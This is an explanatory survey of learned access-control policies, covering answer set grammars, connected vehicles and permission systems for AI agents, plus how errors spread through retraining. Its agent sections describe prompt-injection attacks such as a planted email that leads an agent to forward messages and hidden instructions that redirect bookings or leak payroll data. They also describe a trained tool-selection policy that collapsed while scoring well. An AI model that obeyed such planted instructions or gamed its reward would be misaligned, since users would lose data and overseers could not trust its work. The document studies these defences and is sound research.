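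Such a check can go out of date. Bertino and colleagues describe one policy that lets every member of a cryptography project modify its new code libraries, and another that forbids postdocs from doing so. The two conflict only if a postdoc belongs to the project, so a device could correctly find no conflict and then have one after a postdoc joins.

A receiving device can also adapt a policy to its own experience. *FLAP* (Abu Jabal, Bertino and colleagues, 2020; presented at a security conference in 2023) describes a method that compares one organisation's rule with another's log. For example, if one army lets medics view drone video and a second army's log shows that it has allowed this only during rescues, the second army could adopt the rule with that extra condition. If the log contains no relevant requests, however, the method transfers the rule unchanged. This is convenient for an organisation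 with little data, but it means the organisation accepts a partner's rule most readily where it has the least evidence about it. Under default deny, the same lack of evidence would lead to a refusal.

The organisations may not want to share their logs, which can reveal who works on what. *Enhancing Access Control in Distributed Systems Through Intelligent ABAC Policy Mining*, a later proposal, avoids sharing logs by having each organisation build an initial policy from its own. The system then combines these policies. Bertino and colleagues point out that a device needs another policy to decide how to combine material from partners it only partly trusts. They suggest generating that policy as well, but do not say what it should contain or where its examples would come from.

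### Learning access rules in XACML

The three faulty XACML rules described earlier came from this learner. Bertino and colleagues took the examples from a public set of conformance tests, which check whether software follows the XACML standard. They counted a learned policy as correct if it was similar to the original. They show samples but give no error rate, so the case study is more useful for seeing the learner's mistakes than for judging its accuracy.

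Bertino and colleagues suggest that statistics about the examples might have led the learner to a more general rule than the one about age, and that requiring a target would have excluded the rule with the vague subject. Filtering the examples can stop the learner from treating "Not Applicable" as a decision, but so can a grammar that requires every rule to end in "permit" or "deny". The grammar prevents this mistake even when somebody forgets to filter the examples.

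Bertino and colleagues also suggest restrictions based on where a policy comes from. A policy from a small organisation with few roles may be unsuitable for a large one with a complicated hierarchy, even if both use the same names. People have to add all these restrictions. The faulty policies got through because the learner's limits did not exclude them, and Bertino and colleagues worked out most of the missing limits by looking at the results.

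### Connected vehicles and supply convoys

Connected vehicles exchange information with nearby vehicles and roadside equipment. In *A Generative Policy Model for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Cunnington, Manatos and colleagues (2019) had vehicles learn policies from knowledge that others nearby shared. The policies are for use when a vehicle can't reliably reach a central management system. They determine whether a vehicle may carry out a driving task, such as adaptive speed control, in a particular region.

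The data set is public. DAIS ITA's *CAVPolicy*, from the American and British research alliance behind AGENP, contains 239,580 records. They cover six vehicles, six regions, five driving tasks and 11³ = 1,331 combinations of weather, visibility and traffic. Each vehicle, region and task has a level of driving automation, on a scale from 0 (a human does everything) to 5 (the vehicle never needs a human). The correct answer is to approve a task only if neither the vehicle's level nor the region's is below the task's. In answer set programming, two constraints can express this:

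```
:- vehicle_level(V), task_level(T), V < T.
:- region_level(R), task_level(T), R < T.
```

A level 3 vehicle in a level 4 region may therefore carry out a level 1 task. In extreme conditions, every task counts as level 5, so only a level 5 vehicle in a level 5 region may proceed. Of the 180 combinations of vehicle, region and task, the rule allows 90 in good conditions and five in extreme ones.

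Bertino and colleagues report that the answer set grammar learned complex policies more accurately and from fewer examples than shallow machine learning, meaning methods without many-layered neural networks. DAIS ITA's *Answer Set Grammar for Efficient Generation of Policies in Coalition Environments* makes a similar claim about the group's work on vehicles and military supplies. Neither account gives accuracy figures or sample sizes, so they support the claim that the grammar did better but don't show by how much.

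The direction is plausible. A decision tree, a common shallow method, usually compares one value at a time with a fixed number. To learn that the vehicle's level must be at least as high as the task's, it needs separate tests for different levels and enough examples to learn each test. A symbolic learner can adopt the comparison `V < T` in one step if the candidate rules include it.

However, someone has to include that comparison among the candidate rules, so part of the advantage comes from human knowledge about what a good policy looks like. The researchers also generated the approvals and rejections from a model they had written by hand, so there was certainly a simple rule to find, as in the usual tests of policy miners.

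The work on military supplies has the same limitation. In *Using an ASG based Generative Policy to Model Human Rules*, White, Ingham and colleagues (2019) had the learner reconstruct rules for a resupply mission from example decisions at different times and in different situations. It succeeded, but the researchers had written those rules themselves to imitate how people make policy. Learning from real missions would be harder because, as Bertino and colleagues mention, a coalition may later accept a risk it once rejected. Old and new decisions would then contradict each other unless the context recorded how much risk the coalition was willing to take.

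Bertino and colleagues also argue that symbolic rules cope better with change than statistical models do. They imagine a statistical policy that rates the data from two coalition partners. One partner leaves, and the other knows that nobody else can check some of its data. It now has less reason to be accurate, and the policy becomes useless without warning. With symbolic rules, an analyst could look for such missing dependencies. This is an advantage only if the analyst thinks to look, because a rule such as "accept data from partner B" would also fail without warning.

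### Speed, scale and who writes the grammar

A small set of candidate conditions can produce a very large search. Suppose a grammar has 20 conditions and each learned rule may contain up to three of them. That gives 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,350 possible rules, and about 409 million ways to choose three different ones. Good learners avoid trying them all, but every new condition enlarges the search. Law and colleagues show that restricting which features of answer set programming a grammar may use makes some of the basic checks computationally easier, but it also prevents people from expressing certain conditions.

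Speed matters because a drone or vehicle has limited computing power and may need an answer immediately. Bertino and colleagues list learning in real time as an open problem. A device doesn't have to learn before each decision, since the decision point can use the policies it already has. But the situation may change faster than the device can learn. Until the new policy is ready, the device must either apply one meant for other circumstances or refuse requests that may be urgent. People should choose between these in advance, taking into account that a camera can safely refuse requests more often than a vehicle in traffic can.

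The grammar may be the hardest part to scale. Bertino and colleagues expect people to state their intentions in ordinary language and want software to at least partly automate turning these into grammars. Such software could make the same errors as the translation systems described earlier, with wider effects. Dropping "for their team" from a handbook sentence produces one bad rule, but dropping a condition from a constraint in the grammar weakens the limit on every policy the device generates. The grammar may also lack terms the device needs. If it has no way to express an end date, the device cannot write a permission that expires with the mission.

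For the connected vehicles, the finished rule is shorter than the grammar, candidate rules and examples that a learner would need to find it, so anyone who already knew the rule could just write it down. AGENP is worth the effort when people can recognise a good policy but can't state the condition, or when the condition changes so often that they would have to keep rewriting it. The experiments don't establish how common those situations are. DAIS ITA put the system at readiness level 4 out of 9, meaning researchers had validated it in a laboratory but not in a real environment.

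### Answer set grammars for language models

Later work uses answer set grammars to control what language models write. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and software can block any token that would make a valid result impossible. *SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2025) does this with handwritten answer set grammars. The grammar determines which continuations are allowed, so the output satisfies the constraints even if the model is unreliable.

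*Learning and Enforcing Context-Sensitive Control for LLMs* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and colleagues, 2025) extends the method by learning the constraints. A language model first writes many strings that satisfy a context-free grammar. An oracle, a program that applies the correct rule, labels each string valid or invalid, and the ILASP-based learner finds constraints that fit the labels. The model then writes new strings under those constraints without the oracle.

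In one test, the model had to write a string with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in that order, such as "aabbcc". In the other, only the numbers of a's and b's had to match. Llama 1B, a very small model, produced valid strings 20.0% of the time in the first test and 6.7% in the second. With the learned constraints, it reached 100% in both. The best unconstrained model in the comparison, OpenAI's o4-mini, reached 90.0% and 93.3%. Newer models would probably do better without constraints, but a high score is weaker than a guarantee that every output satisfies the rule.

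A system could combine the two approaches by letting a language model draft access policies while an answer set grammar excludes those outside human limits. This would help with drafts that break a known limit, but not with valid drafts that are unwise. The learned constraints would also be only as good as the examples they were learned from. Albinhassan and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling may not cover larger sets of constraints. They also had an oracle to label their examples, a short Python program that counted letters. Nobody can write such a program for an access policy without already knowing which requests to permit, so people would have to supply the labels.

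## Learned permissions for AI agents

No program can label an AI agent's actions as right or wrong in advance, so designers use other evidence to decide what to permit. Some systems learn from recordings of the agent at work. Others use a reward that scores finished tasks, and still others start from the user's request and past choices.

### Why a fixed list fits badly

An ordinary phone app needs the same few things each time it runs, such as the camera or the user's location. An agent receives a goal and works out the steps as it goes. While booking a flight, it may need a passport number, a calendar or a credit card, depending on what the airline's website asks for. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain why the two usual ways of requesting permission on phones don't work well for agents. Asking at installation requires knowing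 in advance what the agent will need, and asking at the moment of use interrupts the user many times in one task.

The same action can also be right in one task and wrong in another. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) gives the example of deleting an email, where the right choice depends on what the email contains and what the user is trying to do. A fixed list of permissions must either allow or forbid deletion in every task. In practice, such lists tend to allow too much. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, offers at least 15 tools in every session, including one that can run any command on the computer. A session that only summarises a document uses one tool, according to *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026).

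The permissions an agent needs also depend on its plan. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that could analyse approved records on the user's own machine or send a larger set of records to an outside service. If both plans produce a good report, the task itself doesn't require the outside service. With A(π) for the permissions that plan π needs and G for those the user has already granted, the agent should look for an adequate plan with

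A(π) ⊆ G

and request more only if it finds none. This is a problem for any method that learns from what an agent did before. If the agent always used the outside service, the learned policy will permit sending records there, even though the agent could have managed without it.

### Recording an agent at work

Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTGUARDIAN*, built a system that watches an agent for a while and then limits it to similar behaviour. It works in five steps:

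1. **Staging.** People use the agent for ordinary requests while the software records its prompts, reasoning and tool calls.
2. **Tool sequences.** The software builds a graph of the orders in which the agent used its tools. In one example, a research agent listed files, read some of them and then searched the web. It may not begin with a web search, because no recording does.
3. **Clustering.** The software turns each tool call into 150 numbers, 64 of which represent the tool's input. The rest cover the agent's reasoning, the type of tool, the result, and quantities such as the time of day. Calls with similar numbers go into one cluster.
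4. **Generalisation.** For each cluster, the software notes the range of each quantity and looks for beginnings and endings that the inputs share. It turns these into text patterns. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then merges the patterns into a shorter set that should still cover every legitimate input.
5. **Enforcement.** The software checks each new tool call against the graph and the patterns. If a call fails, the software raises an alert and interrupts the agent.

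If R₁ to R_K are the rules from a tool's K clusters, the software permits a call when

(the graph allows the tool at this point) ∧ (R₁ ∨ R₂ ∨ … ∨ R_K)

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". A call needs to satisfy only one cluster's rule, so a single loose rule can open the tool to almost any input, however strict the others are.

Abaev and colleagues tested the system on a research assistant, which emails summaries to people, and an IT support agent. Each learned from 60 staging runs. The researchers then tried 40 new legitimate requests and 10 improper ones on each. The system missed 2 of the 20 improper requests, both in IT support, and refused 8 of the 80 legitimate ones.

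Both error rates are 10%, but the rate of missed violations is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval (2 out of 20) runs from about 1% to 32%, compared with about 4% to 19% for the other rate (8 out of 80). These intervals also hold only if the test requests resemble what real attackers would try. One of the improper requests to the research assistant had an email address with two @ signs, and another asked for research from 2028. An attacker who uses a well-formed address may be harder to stop. The legitimate requests sent summaries to several domains, including Gmail, so a pattern broad enough to allow all of them might also allow an attacker's Gmail address.

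Knowing where an address came from would help. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey, describes a system called Agent-Sentry that learns from behaviour and also tracks the data behind each argument of a tool call. Such a system could treat an address the user typed differently from one the agent found on a web page.

Of the eight refused requests, four had unusually long inputs or processing times, and four took a path that the staging runs had not covered. Six more legitimate requests failed because the agent's model, GPT-4.1, invented file names or chose irrelevant tools. The software blocked these too, so users saw 14 of 80 requests fail, but the researchers counted the six separately because the agent had made a mistake. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, made 37 such mistakes. Abaev and colleagues also found that a weak model's planning errors can enter the staging records and make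 the resulting policy worse.

### Why ten recordings permitted everything

The researchers also built policies from 10 and 30 staging runs. With 10 runs, the pattern for the file-writing tool accepted almost any text. This is surprising because the rule miners described earlier tended to produce overly strict rules when they had few examples.

Abaev and colleagues do not give a cause, but it may lie in the generalisation step. Suppose ten recordings contain ten file names on ten different subjects. The names may share only the ending ".txt", so the only pattern that covers them all has a wildcard for everything before it. With 60 recordings, several names may come from the same folder, so the software can put them in their own cluster and keep the folder's name in the pattern.

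A wildcard allows every request, so it gets a perfect score if researchers test it only on legitimate ones. Designers could avoid wildcards by having the software prompt a person whenever it finds no useful pattern.

### A rule that doesn't match its description

Abaev and colleagues print a sample rule for the research agent's file-reading tool. It contains this pattern:

```
\./(Cars/[^\s]*|AI/ai\-[^\s]*\-2025|[^\s]*)\.txt
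```

The vertical bars separate three alternatives. The last is just `[^\s]*`, which matches any run of characters without a space, so the rule accepts any path that starts with "./", ends with ".txt" and has no spaces. The researchers, however, describe the rule as limiting the agent to text files in two folders, Cars and AI, with further limits on names in the AI folder.

| Requested file | Described rule | Printed rule |
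|---|---|---|
| `./Cars/engines.txt` | permit | permit |
| `./AI/ai-chips-2025.txt` | permit | permit |
| `./AI/passwords.txt` | deny | permit |
| `./payroll/salaries.txt` | deny | permit |

If the system enforced the rule as printed, the limits on folders had no effect. The mistake may be only in the figure. It may also be that the agent read one file outside the two folders during staging and the language model added a wildcard to cover it. An automatic comparison of the three alternatives would have revealed the problem, because the last one accepts everything the other two accept.

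Deleting the wildcard would only partly fix the rule. In a file path, ".." means the folder above, so `./Cars/../payroll/salaries.txt` leads to the payroll folder. The path still begins with "./Cars/" and ends with ".txt", so it matches the first alternative. The software has to work out which file a path leads to before comparing it with the rule.

### Rewarding a system for showing fewer tools

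Recordings show which tools an agent used, but not whether it could have managed with fewer. A system could find out by trying different sets of tools and receiving a reward for each result. Sidik and Rokach built AgentWarden on this principle. Before each session, it decides which of 17 tools to tell the agent about, since an agent is unlikely to call a tool it hasn't been told about.

A small language model first reads the user's opening message and assigns the task to one of six types, such as summarisation, email or "unknown". A neural network receives this type and the user's trust level, and outputs a yes or no for each tool. There are 2¹⁷ = 131,072 possible combinations. The network is a policy in the reinforcement-learning sense, and the list of tools that it produces is a security policy. Its reward is

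R = 1.0 · U − 0.3 · (1 − SER) − 5.0 · P

U is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. SER, the "skill economy ratio", is the number of tools the agent used divided by the number it was shown. P is the number of calls that a separate safety filter blocked.

Suppose an email task needs two tools. If the system shows only those two and the agent succeeds, the reward is 1.0. If it shows all 17 and the agent still succeeds, SER is 2/17 and the reward is about 0.74. One blocked call in that second session would lower the reward to about −4.26. The weights therefore penalize a blocked call much more than a failed task, while showing 15 unnecessary tools lowers the reward by only about a quarter of a point.

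People also set hard constraints that the network cannot override, whatever it learns. The `exec` tool, which runs commands, requires a trust level of at least 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. The system never shows the tools for starting additional agents. The `exec` constraint conflicts with the safety filter, which always blocks that tool, so a highly trusted user's agent could see `exec` but have every call to it refused.

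Across 100 tasks, the agent saw an average of 4.5 tools with the complete system, 5.8 with hand-written rules for each task type, and 13.0 in an uncontrolled session. Most of the reduction came from sorting tasks into types, and the learned policy removed about one more tool.

Even this small gain is doubtful. Sidik and Rokach acknowledge that both of their trained policies "collapsed" in production testing and showed only the memory-search tool, whatever the task. That is hard to reconcile with an average of 4.5 tools. When the software detects a collapse, it returns to the hand-written rules.

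The researchers blame the simulated training environment, which treated tool use as a fixed fraction of the tools shown. The reward formula suggests there was another problem too. An agent with only memory search cannot send an email, so U should be 0, and showing all 17 tools should score better. Perhaps the simulation counted tasks as successful even when the necessary tools were missing, or perhaps longer lists led to blocked calls. With a penalty of 5, a block in about 15% of sessions would be enough for a useless list to outscore the full one.

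The size of the reported efficiency gain is also unclear. Sidik and Rokach give both a 337% increase and a factor of 10.5, which is an increase of about 950%. The larger figure compares a batch of 500 generated tasks with 20 live sessions, so part of the difference may come from the tasks.

The safety results depend less on learning. In the batch of 500 tasks, a fixed rule blocked all 70 attempts to use `exec`. Of the batch's 100 adversarial tasks, the agent's own model refused 54 and the safety filter stopped 38. The other 8 did not lead to any dangerous tool calls.

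The system did much worse against the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. The share of successful attacks fell only from 90.3% to 88.9%. Hiding unnecessary tools does little against an attack that uses a tool the task needs, as in the earlier example of the forwarded invoices.

Reward can also train the agent itself to use less access. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, define how much authority each task needs and penalise the agent for exceeding it. They check each action before it runs, then check its observed effects. They conclude that this training is a useful addition to permission checks and to isolating the agent from the rest of the computer, but does not replace either.

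### Writing a policy for one request

A user's request is often better evidence of which permissions an agent needs than an average over old tasks. Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, uses a language model to write a new policy for each request. The model receives the request, descriptions of the tools, and context that the developer has marked as trusted, such as the user's name and the list of email addresses. It doesn't see the contents of emails or files, so instructions hidden there cannot influence the policy. Ordinary software then enforces the policy without a language model.

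In one example, Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The policy forbids deleting email and permits sending it if the sender matches "alice", the recipient's address contains "@work.com" and the subject contains "urgent". The model also writes a reason for each rule, so a person can check it.

Here again, the explanation and the rule differ. According to the explanation, the recipient must be on the list of work addresses, but the printed pattern accepts anyone at work.com. It also accepts an outside address such as eve@work.com.example.net, because it doesn't require the address to end after "work.com". Someone who approves the policy after reading only the explanation would think it is stricter than it is.

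Tsai and Bagdasarian tested an agent on 20 file and email tasks, five times each. The agent completed 14.0 tasks on average without a policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that permitted everything except deletion, and none under one that forbade all changes. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort email. Conseca stopped this in every task except the one where the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

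The result is promising, but the test used only one planted message and a small set of tasks that the researchers wrote. Some failures came from policies that forbade harmless steps, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary. The test version also trusted file names, so if a user saved an attachment that an attacker had named, any instruction in the name could reach the model that writes the policy.

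Conseca works less well when the user's request doesn't specify what the agent will need to do. If a user asks the agent to do whatever her manager asked for in an email, the model has to write the policy without seeing that email. The policy may then permit too much or block actions the job requires.

### Changing the policy during the task

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change as the agent works. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a language model plans which tools the agent will need, in what order, and with what arguments. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, a hidden instruction to book one from London to New York fails the check against this plan, even though both use the same booking tool.

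If the agent departs from the plan, the system decides what to do from the kind of tool:

- It permits a tool that only reads, such as one that opens the inbox.
- If a tool changes data or contacts someone outside, a second language model judges whether the call fits the user's request. If it does, the system permits the call and adds it to the plan. If not, the system asks the user.

A third component looks for instructions in tool results that conflict with the request, and removes them before the agent stores the results in memory. Li and colleagues measured the effect of each part on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, an older, small model:

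| Protection | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.55% | 30.67% |
| Fixed plan | 43.22% | 2.14% |
| Plan that can change | 58.48% | 5.41% |
| Plan that can change, with instructions removed | 57.29% | 1.35% |

The fixed plan stopped most attacks but also blocked about a third of the tasks the agent could otherwise complete. It did worst on tasks with three or more steps. Letting the plan change recovered most of the blocked tasks but more than doubled the share of successful attacks. Each change the language model approves expands the agent's permissions without a person seeing it, whereas Progent, the permission system mentioned earlier, requires approval for expansions. Removing the hidden instructions reduced successful attacks again. The researchers counted every question to the user as a refusal, so the results don't depend on users giving good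 answers.

The rule that reading is always safe can let an agent leak private data. Suppose the user asks the agent to email a trip summary to a colleague, and a hidden instruction leads it to open a payroll file. The system permits this because the agent is only reading. If the agent then includes the salaries in the email, the tool and recipient still match the plan. The planner can't fix the wording in advance because the agent hasn't written the summary yet. Unless the system removes the hidden instruction in time, it has little to stop the disclosure.

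On AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, all the defences did poorly. Those that added instructions to the prompt still let more than 35% of attacks succeed, and most of the others refused too much. CaMeL, which fixes the order of steps and the movement of data before the agent begins, completed no tasks. DRIFT had the best balance of security and usefulness, but Li and colleagues conclude that current defences are still far from ready for practical use.

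### Keeping safety checks for later

Conseca and DRIFT write a new policy for each request. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) warn in *AGrail* that a model doing this may misread the task, and so permit something dangerous or block something harmless. They wanted a system that would remember which checks had been useful.

One system uses two copies of the same language model. When the agent proposes an action, the first copy searches a memory for checks used on similar actions and revises them or adds new ones. The second copy applies the checks, sometimes with the help of other software, and deletes any that seem wrong or redundant. If the agent wants to move a file, for instance, the system may check whether the destination already has a file with the same name, because the move could overwrite it. The system then saves the revised checks for next time.

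On a test of rules for web agents, memory raised the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 95.6% to 99.1% and that of GPT-4o-mini from 67.9% to 84.1%. On tasks in an operating system, the system allowed 95.6% of harmless actions and stopped every prompt injection. It was less reliable against hidden elements in web pages, where one type of attack succeeded 28% of the time with Claude and 26% with GPT-4o.

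When Luo and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the accuracy of the weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, varied by about 8 percentage points around an average of 72.8%, while Claude's varied by about 1 point. Two offices with the same agent and the same requests could therefore end up with different policies just because the requests arrived in a different order.

In another experiment, the researchers filled the memory with irrelevant checks and repeated one action. After about four rounds, the memory settled close to the right set of checks. But the right checks came from written rules, and the system normally receives such rules as input. The experiment therefore shows that the system can turn people's rules into useful checks, but not that it can discover a rule nobody gave it.

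The memory also has no independent source of correction. If the second model deletes a good check because it seems too strict, the next similar action may go through. The later design *SafeCoEvo* (2026) stores a permission lesson only when official feedback on a finished task supports it. Each lesson must also describe harmless exceptions, so that one mistake doesn't make the agent refuse every similar action.

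### Predicting what a user would share

Wu and colleagues asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide which data it could share in situations involving health, finance, entertainment and other subjects. The researchers then used some of each person's decisions to try to predict the rest.

The system combines two methods. A language model reads examples of the user's earlier choices, which lets it judge types of data it hasn't encountered before. Collaborative filtering, the method behind many film recommendations, finds people who made similar choices and uses their decisions. The combination was right 85.1% of the time. Accuracy was 66.9% without any history from the user, and decisions from only one to four requests raised it by 10.8%.

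The system can also act only when it is confident, which raises accuracy to 94.4%. The user then still makes at least a quarter of the decisions, and perhaps almost three-quarters; the paper's wording allows both readings.

Wu and colleagues also report a precision of 92.8% and a recall of 85.2%. If these describe decisions to share, users would have shared about 93% of the data that the assistant shared, and the assistant shared about 85% of the data that users were willing to share. Together with the overall accuracy, these figures imply that the assistant would also share about 15% of the data that users wanted to withhold. That would be a high rate for passport numbers or medical records, though the harm from a mistake varies with the data.

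Wu and colleagues found that participants often gave the assistant too little or too much access, so a system that copies their choices will copy their mistakes. With collaborative filtering, one person's data may also go to a company partly because other people were willing to share theirs. Their choices may help predict what that person wants, but they are not consent from that person.

### What each method has to trust

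The methods need different things to be reliable, and an attacker or a mistake can affect each at a different point.

| Evidence | What has to be trustworthy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded behaviour | The staging runs, since contaminated records teach the wrong lesson | The policy permits an attack or a bad habit that occurred during staging |
| Reward | The measure of success and the training environment | The policy scores well without letting the agent do its work |
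| The user's request | The request, the trusted context and the model that interprets them | The model permits more than the user meant |
| Saved safety checks | The models' judgement of earlier actions | A mistaken change affects later tasks |
| Past choices | The user's answers and the comparison with other people | The assistant shares data that this user would have withheld |

AgentGuardian and Conseca enforce their finished rules with fixed software, so a prompt injection can't make the checker ignore them. DRIFT and AGrail use language models to judge some actions during the task. This helps with unexpected situations, but an attacker may be able to influence those models. When Li and colleagues tried attacks designed specifically for the component that removes hidden instructions, the share of successful attacks rose by at most 0.7 percentage points. That is encouraging, although attackers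 with more time may find better attacks.

All of these systems would have trouble if a user told her agent to do whatever her manager asked by email. An attacker could send a message in the manager's name, asking for the latest customer list. Staging records may contain many legitimate messages like this, and the email tool has to be available. A model that reads the user's request could decide that sending the list fits it. The user may also have shared similar lists with her manager before. Nothing learned from these sources proves who sent the message, so the mail system has to verify the sender.

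## How errors spread through learned policies

A bad rule that an administrator writes by hand usually affects only the requests it covers. But if a system learns from that rule, or from decisions based on it, the mistake can reappear in rules that nobody connects with the original. This can happen in five ways. Only some of the evidence comes from tests of security policies, and the rest applies by analogy.

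| How an error spreads | Example | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The system inherits a human mistake | A prohibition copied from a handbook blocks people whom another chapter allows | Security policies |
| The system extends one case to a whole class | A few unusual form entries loosen the rule for every user | Security policies |
| The system learns from its own decisions | A wrong permit becomes an example in the next log | Lending, medicine, AI agents and language models, by analogy |
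| The system passes a rule to others | Several companies adopt one company's faulty rule | Designs for sharing policies, and tests of AI agents' tools by analogy |
| Someone contaminates the examples | Malicious requests enter the data that a firewall learns from | Security policies |

### Mistakes that people made first

Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, measured how often people make mistakes when they list the requests a system must always refuse. Such a list acts as a fixed limit on a learned policy. The researchers took five public policies from ABAC Lab, turned the restrictions in each policy's written description into formal clauses, and used a program to compare the clauses with everything the full policy allows. The largest comparison covered 794,250 combinations.

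One of the researchers wrote 23 clauses from explicit restrictions, and 16 of them (70%) refused something that the policy allowed. Three language models that never saw the formal rules did slightly better, with 63 wrong clauses out of 109 (58%). In 97% of the conflicts, a rule other than the one behind the clause granted the access, so careless reading was not the main cause. For example, suppose the payroll chapter of a handbook says "Only payroll clerks may open salary files", and the audit chapter lets auditors open them too. A clause that faithfully copies the payroll sentence wrongly refuses the auditors.

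Without a check, these lists would have blocked 16% to 78% of everything the policies allow, but with it they blocked nothing legitimate. However, the check needs a complete formal policy, which an organisation still learning its policy doesn't have. A second opinion might not help either, because fifteen of the sentences misled everyone who turned them into clauses, whether human or model.

All of these mistakes were wrong denials, which users tend to report. A wrong permission inherited from an old policy, such as contractors' access to personnel files, would be more likely to go unnoticed.

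### From one case to a whole class

A learner can also turn a few sound decisions into a bad general rule, as it did when, after three grants, it gave all 20 database administrators access to payroll backups. *WAPP* (2026) describes a similar problem in web application firewalls, which inspect requests to a website and block suspicious ones. Its system infers which types, ranges and characters to accept in each form field from what users type there. If some customers have apostrophes in their names, the learned rule may accept apostrophes from everyone, including in text written to attack the database.

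In one test application, the system learned only from legitimate comments, but the resulting rule still accepted 30% of the attacks. The comments contained much of the punctuation that attacks need, and the error came from allowing those characters anywhere in the field. There was no bad example to remove, because each character was harmless in the comment where it appeared.

The paper's most effective remedy is to accept a special character only if it appears in at least 90% of the observed values. But this rule is too strict. With it, the firewall blocked 12 of 15 legitimate values in a login field and every legitimate comment in the test.

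### Learning from the system's own decisions

If a system relearns its policy regularly, its examples include decisions that its previous policy made. Suppose a hospital's system relearns from its log every few months:

1. In March, a nurse practitioner moves from cardiology to oncology. Her entry still lists cardiology, so the policy lets her open 30 heart patients' records.
2. In April, someone corrects her entry.
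3. In May, the system relearns and looks up each person's current department. It finds 30 permits for an oncology nurse practitioner and almost no refusals, because few of her colleagues ever asked. It adds a rule that oncology nurse practitioners may view heart patients' records.
4. Over the summer, her colleagues use the new access, and their permits enter the next log.

By autumn, the log contains permits for a whole department, so the rule appears much better supported than it was in May. But all of that support comes from one outdated entry, and nobody ever decided that oncology should have this access.

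The system's refusals don't provide a matching correction, because nobody can observe whether granting a refused request would have done any harm. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail decisions. A jailed defendant cannot fail to appear for trial, so only released defendants show whether the judge's predictions were right. Medicine has the same problem, because a definitive diagnosis exists only for patients whom doctors chose to test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites research showing that evaluating a model only on those patients can badly bias its measured performance.

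Different errors go unnoticed in access logs and loan records. A hospital seldom learns that it has wrongly permitted access, though wrong denials prompt complaints. A bank learns of a bad loan when the borrower stops paying, but a rejected borrower can't easily prove that he would have repaid. Wrong permits therefore tend to persist in access control, and wrong refusals in lending.

Complaints also stop when people give up on getting access. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a type of feedback loop in which decisions affect who appears in the data. An employee who fails twice to open a file may stop trying, and the next log will then contain no sign that anyone in her job needs it. AI agents may not complain either. Sidik and Rokach designed AgentWarden to learn from its own audit log, which can't show that a tool the agent never saw would have helped.

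### How far retraining can go wrong

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining only on accepted cases can produce a model as far from the right one as its settings allow. The paper uses a deliberately simple example, which can be read as a story about a lender. All applicants would repay, and 90% of them have x = −1 while 10% have x = 1. The lender's model has a single setting, θ, which ranges from 0 to B. It estimates the chance of repayment as 1/(1 + e^(−θx)) and accepts an applicant if θx is at least 0.

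Training chooses the θ with the smallest loss, a measure of how badly the estimates fit the outcomes. The loss depends on whose outcomes the lender can see:

All applicants: 0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ)), smallest at θ = 0

Accepted applicants only: log(1 + e^(−θ)), smallest at θ = B

If the lender could see everyone's outcomes, it would choose θ = 0 and accept everyone. If it starts with any positive θ, it accepts only the smaller group. Everyone in that group repays, which looks like strong support for the model, so retraining raises θ to its maximum, B. If B is 5, the model now puts the larger group's chance of repaying at 0.7%, although the true figure is 100%. The lender will never discover this error from its own records.

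Valdrighi and colleagues propose using real outcomes for accepted cases and assuming, for refused ones, close to the worst outcome within a plausible range. If that range runs from l to u, one round of their method differs from training on complete data by at most

(R/γ) · E[(1 − O)(u − l)]

where O is 1 for an accepted case and 0 for a refused one, E means the average over all cases, and R and γ depend on the data and the loss. If a system refuses 40% of requests and knows nothing about them, the average is 0.4. If human judgement narrows the range to 0.2, it falls to 0.08. In a lending experiment, the method closely matched retraining with every outcome known.

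Another remedy is to test some of the refusals. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) discusses AI systems in which a small model decides which tasks are worth running. It recommends running a small sample of the rejected tasks anyway, because the small model's mistakes otherwise stay hidden. A hospital can't grant refused requests at random, but it can show a random sample of them to someone who knows the staff and ask what the answer should have been. The sample should include permitted requests too, because nobody reports the ones that should have been refused.

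### A simple model of drift

The following model illustrates how wrong permits might accumulate. Its values are assumptions, not measurements. Let e be the wrong-permit rate, as a share of the requests that people would refuse. In each round of relearning, the system loses a share g of its correct refusals, and people find and remove a share c of the wrong permits. Then

e(next) = (1 − c)e + g(1 − e)

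The first term is the wrong permits that survive the round, and the second is the new ones. If e(next) equals e, the rate has stopped changing, which happens at

e = g/(g + c)

Suppose the policy starts with no wrong permits and g is 0.5%. Then e is 0.5% after one round and, if nobody removes anything, about 1.0% after two.

| Rounds | c = 0 | c = 2% | c = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
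| 10 | 4.9% | 4.5% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| 50 | 22.2% | 14.4% | 4.7% |
| Eventually | 100% | 20% | 4.8% |

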